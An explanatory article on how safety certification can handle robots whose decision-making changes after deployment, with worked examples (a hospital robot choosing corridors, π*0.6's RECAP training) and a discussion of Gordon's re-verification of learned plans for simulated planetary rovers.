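# Certifying robots that keep learning how to decide after deployment

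## What it means for a robot to learn how to decide after deployment

A robot that works near people usually needs some form of safety approval before its maker may sell it. The maker describes the robot, analyses what could go wrong, runs tests, and either keeps the results on file or gives them to an outside body to check. This evidence concerns the robot as it was when tested. That causes little trouble for a machine that repeats a programmed movement, because a copy built next year will behave like the one tested.

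Other robots choose between actions by predicting how each would turn out, and some of them keep updating their predictive models from experience on the job. Such a robot may act differently in its tenth month of service than in its first, even though no engineer has modified it. Safety engineers have long worried about this. Luke Muehlhauser's *Kathleen Fisher on High-Assurance Systems* quotes a message that Ken Frith sent to a mailing list on safety-critical systems in 2000 or earlier. Frith asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for a thing that changes itself as it learns, and wrote that the thought of applying formal proofs to such systems "leaves me cold".

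Most robots do not yet learn after deployment. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, found that developers still train the models of most humanoid robots beforehand and then freeze them, so that the parameters (the numbers inside a learned model) no longer change in use. But in 2026 several groups reported robots, some of them in fleets of dozens, that get better at their tasks by learning from their own work.

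### Evaluative decisions

An evaluative decision is a choice that a robot makes by ranking its options according to how good or bad their predicted outcomes are, and many useful machines never make such decisions.

Some robots follow rules. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives the example of a gate that lifts for cars. The gate is always in one of four states (down, raising, up, lowering), and a table lists what to do in each state when a given event occurs. If a sensor detects a car while the gate is down, for example, the gate is raised. Engineers call this a finite state machine. A designer can read and check every line of the table. But the table doesn't include costs or rewards, so it provides no basis for preferring one action to another, and it has no sensible response to an event the designer left out.

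Other machines use feedback control, which means holding some quantity at a set value. A thermostat measures the gap between the actual and the desired temperature and runs the heater until the gap closes. A welding robot corrects the position of its torch in a similar way. Its motor commands differ from one weld to the next, but it does not evaluate whether a different weld would be better.

An evaluative decision needs two further ingredients, a model that predicts and a measure that judges. Gammelli and colleagues write the general problem like this. Let $x_t$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, and $u_t$ the action it takes. The model $f_t$ predicts the next state,

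$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t),$$

and the robot looks for the sequence of actions that makes the total cost

$$J = g_0(x_0, u_0) + g_1(x_1, u_1) + \cdots + g_{T-1}(x_{T-1}, u_{T-1}) + g_T(x_T)$$

as small as possible, where $g_0$, $g_1$ and so on are the costs of the single steps and $g_T$ is the cost of the state in which the robot ends up after $T$ steps. Learning can enter at either place. If $f$ changes, the robot predicts different outcomes. If $g$ changes, it judges the same outcomes differently. Both kinds of change can reverse a choice while the instruction "take the cheapest option" stays exactly as it was.

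The borders are a little blurry. Some feedback controllers predict the results of many candidate movements several times a second and pick the best, so they make simple evaluative decisions. In many robots that run on large neural networks, the ranking happens during training. A value model scores actions, and training pushes the policy (the network that turns camera images and instructions into movements) towards the actions with high scores. That evaluation still shapes the robot's movements at work, but an inspector would not find the robot comparing options.

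### Autonomy and adaptivity

Michael Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, distinguished automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems. An automatic system carries out prescribed activities, and people set any options it has in advance. An adaptive system improves its performance through feedback from its environment, typically by tight, continuous control. An autonomous system decides based on its internal goals and beliefs, including its beliefs about its current situation. Fisher, a computer scientist who has proposed ways to verify the part of a robot that makes such decisions, illustrated the difference with aircraft. An autopilot keeps the plane level and on its path, while the human pilot decides where to go, when to change the route and what to do in an emergency. An autonomous system would take over the pilot's decisions.

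For certification, "adaptive" has to mean that a robot's decisions change because of what it has learned since deployment. Fisher uses the word differently, to describe a feedback controller. An autopilot that corrects for a gust of wind does not meet the certification definition, because it would correct for the same gust in the same way next year.

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) classes a driverless underground train as automated rather than autonomous, because it follows predetermined sequences. The paper then distinguishes behavioural from decisional autonomy. A system with behavioural autonomy finds its own way to a goal that someone else has set. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer defines success with a reward signal and the system learns by trial and error how to earn it. A system with decisional autonomy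 also sets its own sub-goals, and its design leaves open which ones it will pursue and which skills it will learn. A hospital robot that chooses its own route to the pharmacy has behavioural autonomy. If it also started practising with doors when idle because they kept delaying it, it would have some decisional autonomy. Decisional autonomy makes an assessor's job harder because nobody can list the tasks to test. But even a robot with no say in its goals can learn behaviour that its safety evidence doesn't cover.

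Autonomy and adaptivity are separate properties. Van Lier and colleagues come close to equating them when they write that independent decision-making usually leads a system to learn and to modify itself. That may usually be true, but a delivery robot with a frozen model can plan every route for itself without learning anything, and a heating controller with almost no autonomy can learn how slowly a house warms up and start the boiler earlier. European law also distinguishes the two. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set out, includes "varying levels of autonomy" and separately states that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". As the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains, the guidelines treat the ability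 to learn in use as optional. The two properties also weaken safety evidence in different ways, because autonomy makes it hard for an assessor to list everything a robot might do, and adaptivity makes that list go out of date.

### Three routes of change

A deployed robot's decisions can change because its developer retrains the model on data from the field, because the robot updates its own parameters, or because it stores memories that alter later choices without changing its parameters.

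Retraining by the developer is the easiest form of this learning to picture. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, some of which take three to five minutes per attempt. The robots sent records of their attempts to a shared store, including failures and the moments when a person stepped in. A central learner used these records to update the policy and a value model, which estimates how well an action is likely to turn out. The only reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. The updated policy then went back to the robots, and average success reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the same cycle with 96 robots, whose operators only had to reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or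 a failure. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Both results show impressive skill, but a success rate does not measure how often a robot's arm hits someone. Retraining does let the developer test each new version before release, though a cycle of a few hours leaves little time to do so.

When the robot updates its own parameters, the moment is even shorter. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a system in which a learner revises the policy during the working session and delivers new versions between attempts, so that each attempt runs on one version. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that revises its policy in the middle of a task, using its own progress as the reward. The robot cannot return the physical world to an earlier state to try several actions and keep the best, so it learns from the movement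 it actually made. The method in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and updates the robot's model of its own motion, the $f$ in the equation above. Most of that network stays frozen, and the robot tunes one small matrix per layer, which starts at zero. The controller ranks movements by what the model predicts, so updating the model can change which movement the controller chooses.

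Stored memories can change a robot's decisions even when its model is frozen, and an assessor could miss this route more easily than any other. In *Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency* (2026), a frozen policy proposes a movement, and the system then finds a similar stretch of past experience and adjusts the broad shape of the movement to be closer to it, while keeping the fine detail. This raised success from 86.4% to 88.4% across four suites of test tasks. The gain is small, but the robot moved differently while the policy's file stayed identical. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such systems, in which demonstrations, corrections and retained notes change what a network does without changing its parameters.

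It also matters how long a change lasts. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose asking what survives a reset. Some adaptation disappears at the end of the attempt. For example, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes a system that temporarily adjusts the weights of a few layers to the last 8,000 time steps, then discards the adjustment. A tester can always return such a robot to a known state. If a robot keeps what it learned, its behavior depends on its history as well as its original design, and two robots of the same model in two hospitals come to behave differently. Han and colleagues add a further level, at which a system changes how it learns. In their example, a grasping robot detects that it has too little experience with slipping objects and changes how it gathers practice data from then on.

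### A robot chooses a corridor

A small made-up case shows how little has to change. A hospital robot carries medicines between two wards and can take corridor A or corridor B. It picks the one with the lower cost, where

cost = travel time in seconds + 600 × chance of a near-collision.

The developer has decided that one near-collision is as bad as a delay of ten minutes, or 600 seconds. Corridor B takes 90 seconds and carries a 1% chance of a near-collision, so its expected penalty is 90 + 0.01 × 600 = 96. Corridor A takes 60 seconds, but its risk is unknown to the robot. The robot starts with a Beta(1,9) belief about that risk, which is equivalent to having already recorded one near-collision and nine crossings without one. The mean of this belief is 1/10, so corridor A's expected penalty is 60 + 0.10 × 600 = 120, and the robot chooses B.

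Now suppose that cleaners close corridor B for forty nights in a row, so the robot has to make its nightly trip through corridor A, which is empty at that hour. Each crossing without a near-collision adds one to the second number of the belief, which becomes Beta(1,49), with a mean of 1/50. The robot's total for corridor A falls to 60 + 0.02 × 600 = 72, so it starts using A during the day as well. But A is full of visitors and trolleys then, and the true chance of a near-collision is 0.15.

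| Situation | Chance of a near-collision in A | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On delivery (belief) | 0.10 | 120 | 96 | B |
| After 7 quiet nights (belief) | 0.059 | 95 | 96 | A |
| After 40 quiet nights (belief) | 0.02 | 72 | 96 | A |
| Daytime (truth) | 0.15 | 150 | 96 | B |

The code, the rule and the price of 600 are unchanged, and the arithmetic is right, but one number has gone from 9 to 49. Seven quiet nights would have been enough to change the choice.

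The robot's mistake was to pool data from night and day. If it had kept a separate estimate for daytime, that estimate would still be 0.10 and the robot would still take B. A careful designer can spot this mistake with two corridors and two numbers, but no one can read off which distinctions are missing from a network with millions of parameters. The robot will eventually correct itself, but only after putting people at risk. If daytime near-collisions occur at their true rate, the estimate will rise above the tipping point of 0.06 after about 23 daytime crossings, including three or four near-collisions with patients and staff.

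In the example as described, the robot updated its own parameters. It would also have switched corridors if it had kept a log of its crossings and consulted the log each time, which would be a case of stored memory. It would have done the same if the developer had collected night-time logs from the hospital and sent out a new estimate for corridor A.

### How approval works

Regulations, standards, conformity assessment and certification have distinct meanings in this field. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define regulations as the rules, policies and laws that a recognised authority issues to secure safe design and operation. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. ISO 13482, for instance, covers the safety of personal care robots. Conformity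 assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements. Depending on the product, either the manufacturer or an outside body carries it out. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that the product meets the stated requirements, and it is the final step where the law requires an outside verdict. Fisher and colleagues stress that certification is a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, and that most of the standards they reviewed barely covered autonomy or uncertainty.

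Engineers supply the evidence, often in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the evidence concerns safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes near, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers also separate verification from validation. Fisher's slides sum up verification with the usual question "are we building the system right?" and validation with "are we building the right system?" Re-verification means checking, after a change, that the system still has a property it had before.

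All this assumes that the system is in its final form when the assessors see it, and that they can predict the conditions it will meet. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) spell out both assumptions in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* and conclude that factory robots that learn new tasks by watching people satisfy neither. EU machinery law now uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for such learning but does not define it.

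### What a clean record proves

Why not simply run the robot for long enough and count the accidents? Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through $n$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find a 95% upper bound, look for the rate at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

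To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once per million hours, its maker needs about three million hours without a failure, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand robots would need 125 days. A single failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The figure of one per million is realistic. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of a safety requirement for a car, and notes that collecting the data would mean putting unverified vehicles on the road for a long time. The same arithmetic applies per attempt. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested each task 120 times, which is a lot for a robotics paper, but even a perfect score could not rule out a failure rate of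 2.5%.

The bound also holds only for an unchanged system in unchanged conditions. If the developer of the thousand robots sends them a new model every week, each version collects 168,000 hours before the next replaces it. Even if nothing goes wrong, the developer can claim only that there are fewer than 18 failures per million hours, a bound eighteen times too weak, and the count restarts at zero the next week. Hours from earlier versions count only if someone can argue that the change made no difference to the failures in question, and counting failures cannot provide that argument.

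Conventional engineering avoids the three million hours by working out how reliable each sensor, actuator and controller must be for the whole system to be safe enough, and then checking the parts. Leahy and colleagues think this approach will have to evolve before it can deal with how autonomous systems interpret what they sense and plan what to do.

### The robot, its surroundings and the requirement

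Robots that keep learning pose three difficulties for certification, which are easy to confuse because they occur together in practice. The robot changes after the assessor tests it, the conditions it operates in change, and the requirement it must meet is hard to state.

Evidence gathered before a robot learns may not cover what it does afterwards. Suppose the hospital robot's maker had watched a thousand daytime trips before delivery. The robot would have taken corridor B every time, so those trips would not show how it behaves in corridor A. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that a safety claim applies to a particular policy, robot body and set of operating conditions, and that an update can invalidate it. An update may also upset the safeguards around the policy, for example by throwing off a monitor's calibration, so the survey recommends that release tests exercise the new policy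 together with its monitor and fallback. Teaching a robot by safe demonstration does not guarantee that what it learns will be safe either. Eder and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration but ended up moving its hand quite differently, because its grip and hand differed from a person's. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certification based only on a pre-deployment snapshot suits such systems poorly.

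Freezing the model (and the memory) would solve this problem, but it would not help with changing conditions. Nguyen and colleagues note that a robot's surroundings, tasks and users change over years of service, and so does its body as joints wear and sensors lose calibration. Leahy and colleagues add that a robot can change its environment just by being there. Staff in the hospital might start avoiding the corridor it uses, or stop looking out for it. A frozen robot's paperwork stays formally valid even when it no longer describes the robot's actual conditions. This is the best argument for letting robots learn, because an assessor who forbids learning trades its risks for the risk that the robot becomes unsuited to its conditions.

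Even if neither the robot nor the hospital changed, the assessor would still need to know what the robot should do, and no one can test for "decide well". Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect each other to act reasonably, and that turning "reasonable" into a list of requirements is very hard. Fisher and colleagues define a reliable system as one that makes good decisions in all situations, but openly set aside the question of what a good decision is. A good decision often means following a rule, such as stopping at a red light, but occasionally means breaking one, such as driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues add that assessors sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did, a point that Michael Fisher also discussed with Muehlhauser (2014) in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. A car that speeds because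 it has the wrong speed limit needs a different repair from one that speeds because it has judged speeding to be the safest option. The hospital robot has a sound rule but a false belief, and from the outside it looks exactly like a robot that gives no weight to avoiding near-collisions.

David Atkinson worked on autonomous spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before turning to the question of when people should trust machines. In *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, he told Muehlhauser that testing and formal methods have little to do with ensuring desirable behaviour. They catch errors, cases in which the system departs from what its designers intended. A system can therefore pass every test even if the behaviour its designers intended is undesirable.

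The objection may be slightly too strong. Validation is meant to check whether this is the right system, and a formal method can check any desirable property, provided someone manages to write it down. The corridor example shows how much can depend on that. Suppose the developer had set the penalty for a near-collision at 200 seconds instead of 600, and the robot had exact estimates of every risk. By day, the total for corridor A would be 60 + 0.15 × 200 = 90 seconds, and for corridor B 90 + 0.01 × 200 = 92. The robot would take A and have a near-collision on roughly one trip in seven, and comparing its behaviour with its specification would reveal no fault. An assessor could at least find the 200-second penalty and object to it. In the fleet of Wang and colleagues, the value model learns its scores from the robots' own successes and failures, so there is no such written number to object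 to, and the scores change with every update.

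## π*0.6, a robot model that learns from its own work

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for other firms' robots, released π*0.6 (read "pi star 0.6"), a model that enables robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers usually train such models to imitate people operating the robot by remote control. π*0.6 also learned from recordings of its own attempts, including failures.

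Physical Intelligence's announcement, _π*0.6_ (2025), explains a known weakness of imitation. A robot that puts its gripper in slightly the wrong place ends up in a situation slightly different from any in its demonstrations. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors compound until the attempt fails. The robot's own attempts include such situations, but a robot that copied them would repeat its mistakes. The training method therefore needs a way to separate good movements from bad ones.

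### The training loop

In _π*0.6_, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) present a reinforcement learning (RL) method called RECAP, for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". They begin with a model pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, and fine-tune it on demonstrations of a single task. The robot then attempts that task several hundred times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, so the recording shows how to recover.

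The developers use the recordings to train a value function, a second and smaller network that predicts, from what the robot currently sees, how well the rest of the attempt will go. It learns from a simple reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

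Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The value of an observation $o_t$ is the total reward to expect from that moment until the final step $T$:

$$V(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T\right].$$

If success is certain, the value is just minus the number of steps left. (The developers rescale it to lie between −1 and 0, so that long and short tasks are comparable.)

The advantage of an action $a_t$ is the difference between how things went and how the value function predicted they would go. RECAP looks $N$ steps ahead:

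$$A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + \cdots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

$N$ is 50, which is one second at the robot's rate of 50 commands per second. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value is −1,000, meaning 20 seconds of work remain. One second later, it has received a reward of −50. If the value is now −950, the work went as expected and the advantage is zero. If a neat fold has raised the value to −900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. If the shirt has slipped and the value has dropped to −1,200, the advantage is −250. Scoring actions this way helps when a failure shows up long after its cause. In the company's example, a robot grips the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle but doesn't struggle until it tries to insert the holder. An accurate value function would already drop when the robot gripped the holder badly.

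The last step is to train the policy. The developers first label each recorded action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. They generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive, and they always label human corrections positive. They then train the policy to reproduce all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, that input is always "positive".

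This recipe has some theory behind it. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the mixture of people and earlier versions that produced the recordings, and let $I$ stand for "the advantage is above the threshold". The improved policy is

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)} \right)^{\beta}.$$

With β = 1 this reduces to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)$. The robot then picks the sort of action that people or earlier versions of the model took in this situation and that turned out better than expected. A theorem guarantees that such a policy earns at least as much reward on average as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if the advantages are correct, but a learned value function only approximates them.

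Setting β above 1 strengthens the preference for high-advantage actions without retraining. Amin and colleagues warn that high settings can lead to overly aggressive motions, so they keep β moderate. An assessor who approved the network's parameters but not the value of β would miss something that affects how the robot moves.

### Harm to people has no price

If an attempt has a chance $p$ of failing, the value works out as

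$$V = -(\text{expected number of steps left}) - p \times C_{\text{fail}}.$$

The hospital robot's penalty for a corridor had the same form, with one term for time and another for weighted risk. That risk was a near-collision, whereas here it is a badly folded shirt. The π*0.6 robot is penalized for a near-collision with a person only if it delays the task or makes the human rater mark the attempt as a failure.

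The raters' criteria concern the product of the robot's work. The conference version of _π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) lists fold quality and placement for laundry, damage and stable stacking for boxes, and, for espresso, critical mistakes such as dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee. It also plots the value function during a laundry recording in which the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt. The advantage correctly turns negative, but only because the shirt now needs folding again. If the arm had swung just as wildly without touching the shirt, the value would probably have dropped much less, even with someone standing next to the table.

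Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. They report no figures for collisions, contact forces, near misses or how close people came to the arms. The paper is about performance, so this omission is not evidence that the robot is dangerous. But a reward that penalises every step favours speed, and a faster arm hits harder. Someone would need to measure the effect before putting the robot next to people.

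RECAP could partly account for safety if raters marked any attempt with a near miss as a failure. The value function would then learn to predict near misses too. But serious events are rare. A hazard that arises once in 10,000 attempts will probably not appear in a batch of several hundred, so the value function would have no examples to learn from.

### What the robots achieved

Each test robot had three cameras and two stationary arms with grippers. The table compares Amin and colleagues' results for π*0.6 with those for a version that had learned from demonstrations but not yet from its own attempts at the task.

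| Task | Time limit | Data for retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on a button-up shirt) | 500 s | 450 unaided attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 unaided attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
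| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled in the second round, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Most box assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time, which is a nuisance for the factory but harmless to people.

Amin and colleagues write that the robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. (In the company's announcement, the espresso run lasts from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours.) These are good results for a robot doing fiddly work, but they provide very little evidence of safety. If the robot injured no one in 13 hours, the rule of three would let us conclude with 95% confidence only that it injures someone less often than about once every four hours.

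Another experiment tested whether retraining can remove a specific bad habit. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier version often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, reinforcement learning achieved this without any human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. Either way, if an assessor found a dangerous habit, the developer might be able to remove it within days by retraining the robot, though retraining on a batch of badly labelled attempts could presumably introduce a new one.

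### Frozen between rounds

The developers collect a batch of the robot's attempts, retrain the model on their own computers and then install the new version, which does not change until the next round. Amin and colleagues say they worked in batches for convenience, and they suggest continuous updating for future research.

A certifier therefore has a fixed model to test between rounds, though perhaps not for long. According to the conference version, an average round takes roughly 200 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip. With the work spread over 100 such chips, a round would take about two hours.

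Each new version also needs more testing than a small adjustment would. To prevent drift, the developers start every round from the original pre-trained model rather than the previous version, and train it on a larger set of data. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a new version behaves like its predecessor in areas where nobody intended a change. In the box task, for example, the first round of retraining raised the success rate but unintentionally reduced the number of boxes finished per hour, which recovered only in the second round.

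RECAP does all its ranking during training, and Amin and colleagues explain that the robot never uses the value function at work. To find out what the robot learned to prefer, an assessor would have to ask the developer for the value function, the raters' criteria, the size of $C_{\text{fail}}$ and the advantage thresholds. A safety case for such a robot should include all four. It should also name the site, because the developers tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its data.

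### The successors of 2026

Several later systems shorten the time between experience and update. *SOP* (2026) connects a fleet of robots to a central learner that trains while they work, and uses RECAP as one of its two learning methods. The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses failures differently. It takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before a failed attempt ended, looks for similar moments in successful attempts, and trains more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. The robots collect data and receive updates at different times, so they may be running different versions of the policy at any given moment, and a certificate for the fleet would then cover several systems.

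Physical Intelligence itself moved to learning within a practice session. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, freeze the large model and train two small networks beside it. One of them, the critic, predicts how well a short sequence of movements will turn out. The other, the actor, modifies the movements that the large model proposes. The actor's training maximises

$$Q(x, a) - \beta \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2,$$

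where $Q$ is the critic's score in situation $x$, $a$ is the actor's movement, $\tilde{a}$ is the large model's proposal and β now sets how strongly the second term holds the actor to that proposal. With between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data per task, success on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%.

The second term penalizes the actor for moving away from the proposal but sets no limit on how far it can move if the critic predicts a large enough gain. Freezing the large model and letting only a small part learn may therefore not make the robot easier to certify than one whose whole network changes. When plugging in a network cable, the robot learned to press and wiggle the connector if the first try failed, which no human demonstrator had done. This worked well, but an assessor who had reviewed every demonstration would not have known that the robot would start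 pushing.

In these studies people still supervised the learning, if only by labelling outcomes. There is less evidence of robots that change once customers have them. The clearest case is a service that Physical Intelligence announced in October in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload data from their own robots, fine-tune the company's latest model and run the fine-tuned version over the internet. One early user, Almond, spent four days on this cycle to get its robot to smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly. Another, Actor, uses a wheel loader with nobody in the cab to fill dump trucks on a commercial job in Utah.

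The customer decides when to retrain the model, so these robots do not change by themselves. They are still awkward to certify, because the customer did not build the model and in some cases did not build the robot either, and because the model runs on a server rather than in the robot. Physical Intelligence also says it can update the underlying models rapidly. A certifier would want to know whether such an update leaves a customer's approved model unchanged.

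Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, also shared its data with Physical Intelligence, which reports that including this data in pre-training halved the number of human interventions per load. Robot.com, a delivery-robot firm, is working with Physical Intelligence on a custom model for its wheeled humanoid. It had placed nearly 40 of these robots with about a dozen customers by June 2026, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). This deployment is commercial, but it isn't evidence that the robots learn on site.

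Le Fil Robotique's *Skild AI utilise l'IA physique de NVIDIA pour apprendre de nouvelles tâches* (2026) reports that Skild AI's S1 model can learn a new task from a single demonstration video without any change to its parameters. If customers can supply the video, one with a phone can give the robot a task that no assessor has seen it do.

### A simulated robot that chooses what to learn

People choose the task in all of these systems. *Continual Growth of Autonomous Robots through Independent and Parallel Large-Small Model Collaboration* (Su, 2026) describes a robot that chooses for itself what to investigate, though so far only in simulation. Small models handle routine work while a large language model reviews the robot's experience for things worth learning. If judging objects by colour becomes unreliable, for example, the language model might suggest looking from another distance or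 under different light. The robot then gathers measurements, trains a small model on them and validates it before use.

Accuracy in changing environments rose from 58.10% to 70.14%, and the number of object families the robot mastered rose from one to two. A simpler exploration method without a language model mastered three, so the experiment is weak evidence that the language model helped. It is more useful for showing what certifiers may face later. An assessor of the box-folding robot at least knows its task, whereas Su's robot has what van Lier and colleagues call decisional autonomy. Su's robot checks each new model before adopting it and rechecks old ones before reusing them, a rudimentary form of re-verification. But these checks test whether predictions are accurate, and the robot runs in a simulation, where a wrong prediction cannot hurt anyone.

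### How ready the models are for industry

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, March 2026) assesses 324 robot models of this kind against 149 criteria. Two of the three researchers work at Siemens, which makes factory automation equipment. The team rated the models using a language model, whose ratings they validated against those of experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in one or two areas rather than in all of them. The researchers describe their rating method as conservative, so the team may have marked some models down for things the models' papers leave out.

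The survey ranks methods of robot control on five levels, from fixed rules to generalist robots that take on new tasks from an instruction or a demonstration. Kube and colleagues place today's foundation models on the fourth level, and name robust online adaptation and safe operation under uncertainty among the abilities needed for the fifth. Industry therefore wants robots to be both more adaptable and safe, which would require their safety rules to hold after every round of retraining as well as before the first. RECAP's training loop does not represent such rules, so something outside the learned model, such as a separate safety controller, would have to enforce them.

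## Simulated planetary rovers that re-check their plans after learning

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon proposed that a robot should verify its plan again after each change it learns, to keep its safety rules in force, and worked out which changes need no new check. Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, was then at the US Navy's AI research centre. Her title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm.

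For a simple kind of robot, her proofs provide the argument a maker needs to count an earlier version's test hours towards certifying a new one.

### The lander and its rovers

Gordon's running example is a mission like Mars Pathfinder, with a lander and two rovers. One rover collects samples far away, and the other carries them to the lander, which transmits data to Earth. The robots exist only in simulation, and she describes their plans as simplified rather than realistic.

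Each plan is a finite state machine in which a state may permit several actions. At every time step, a robot takes one of the permitted actions, observes what the other robots did and moves to its next state. The lander, for example, has three states: transmitting, pausing and receiving.

Learning happens in two phases. Before launch, an evolutionary algorithm starts with random plans, alters them, scores the results and keeps the better ones. The designers verify the best plan and repair it if necessary. After landing, the robots keep altering their plans in small steps, for instance to cope with a broken transmitter. Gordon calls each kind of change a learning operator.

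The plans do not specify how a robot chooses among its permitted actions. Gordon assumes that it uses further criteria, such as sensor readings, so its evaluative decisions fall outside the plan that she verifies. The proof still holds whichever permitted action the robot comes to prefer, because it covers all of them. If the hospital robot's plan had permitted only corridor B by day, the robot could not have changed its daytime route after forty quiet nights in corridor A, but someone would have had to know that it needed such a rule.

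### Model checking

Model checking searches every state that a plan can reach to find out whether the plan has a required property. It either confirms that the property holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of actions that violates the property.

Gordon considers two kinds of property. A safety property requires that something never happens. In her example, a rover never delivers while the lander transmits, because the lander might otherwise be receiving new data while sending old data to Earth. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that if a rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. In symbols, these are

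$$\Box \neg p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box (p \rightarrow \Diamond q),$$

where □ means "at every step" and ◇ means "at this step or a later one". (Her paper calls them Invariance and Response properties.) "Safety" has a technical meaning here. A clash between delivering and transmitting would spoil some data, but it would not injure anyone.

Properties like these involve several robots, so the model checker has to search their combined plan. The number of states multiplies with each robot, so three robots with 45 states each have 45³ = 91,125 combined states. A robot that learns often may not have time to search them all after every change.

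### Three changes to a three-state plan

A made-up plan with three states shows how learning can break either property. One rover, R, and the lander, L, share the plan and start in the state Gather.

| State | Permitted actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | R collects, L transmits | Gather |
| Gather | R collects, L pauses | Dock |
| Dock | R delivers, L pauses | Unload |
| Unload | R delivers, L receives | Gather |

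R has to dock before L can receive the samples, so a delivery takes two steps. No row combines delivering with transmitting, so the safety property holds. Every delivery that begins in Dock leads to Unload, where L receives, so the liveness property holds too.

Suppose L's transmitter breaks and the robots delete the first row. They can now only go round the remaining cycle, and both properties still hold.

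Suppose instead that L learns to save time by transmitting while R docks. The third row becomes "R delivers, L pauses or transmits", which violates the safety property. A model checker would return a two-step counterexample, in which R collects while L pauses and then R delivers while L transmits. The liveness property still holds, because the robots still go on to Unload.

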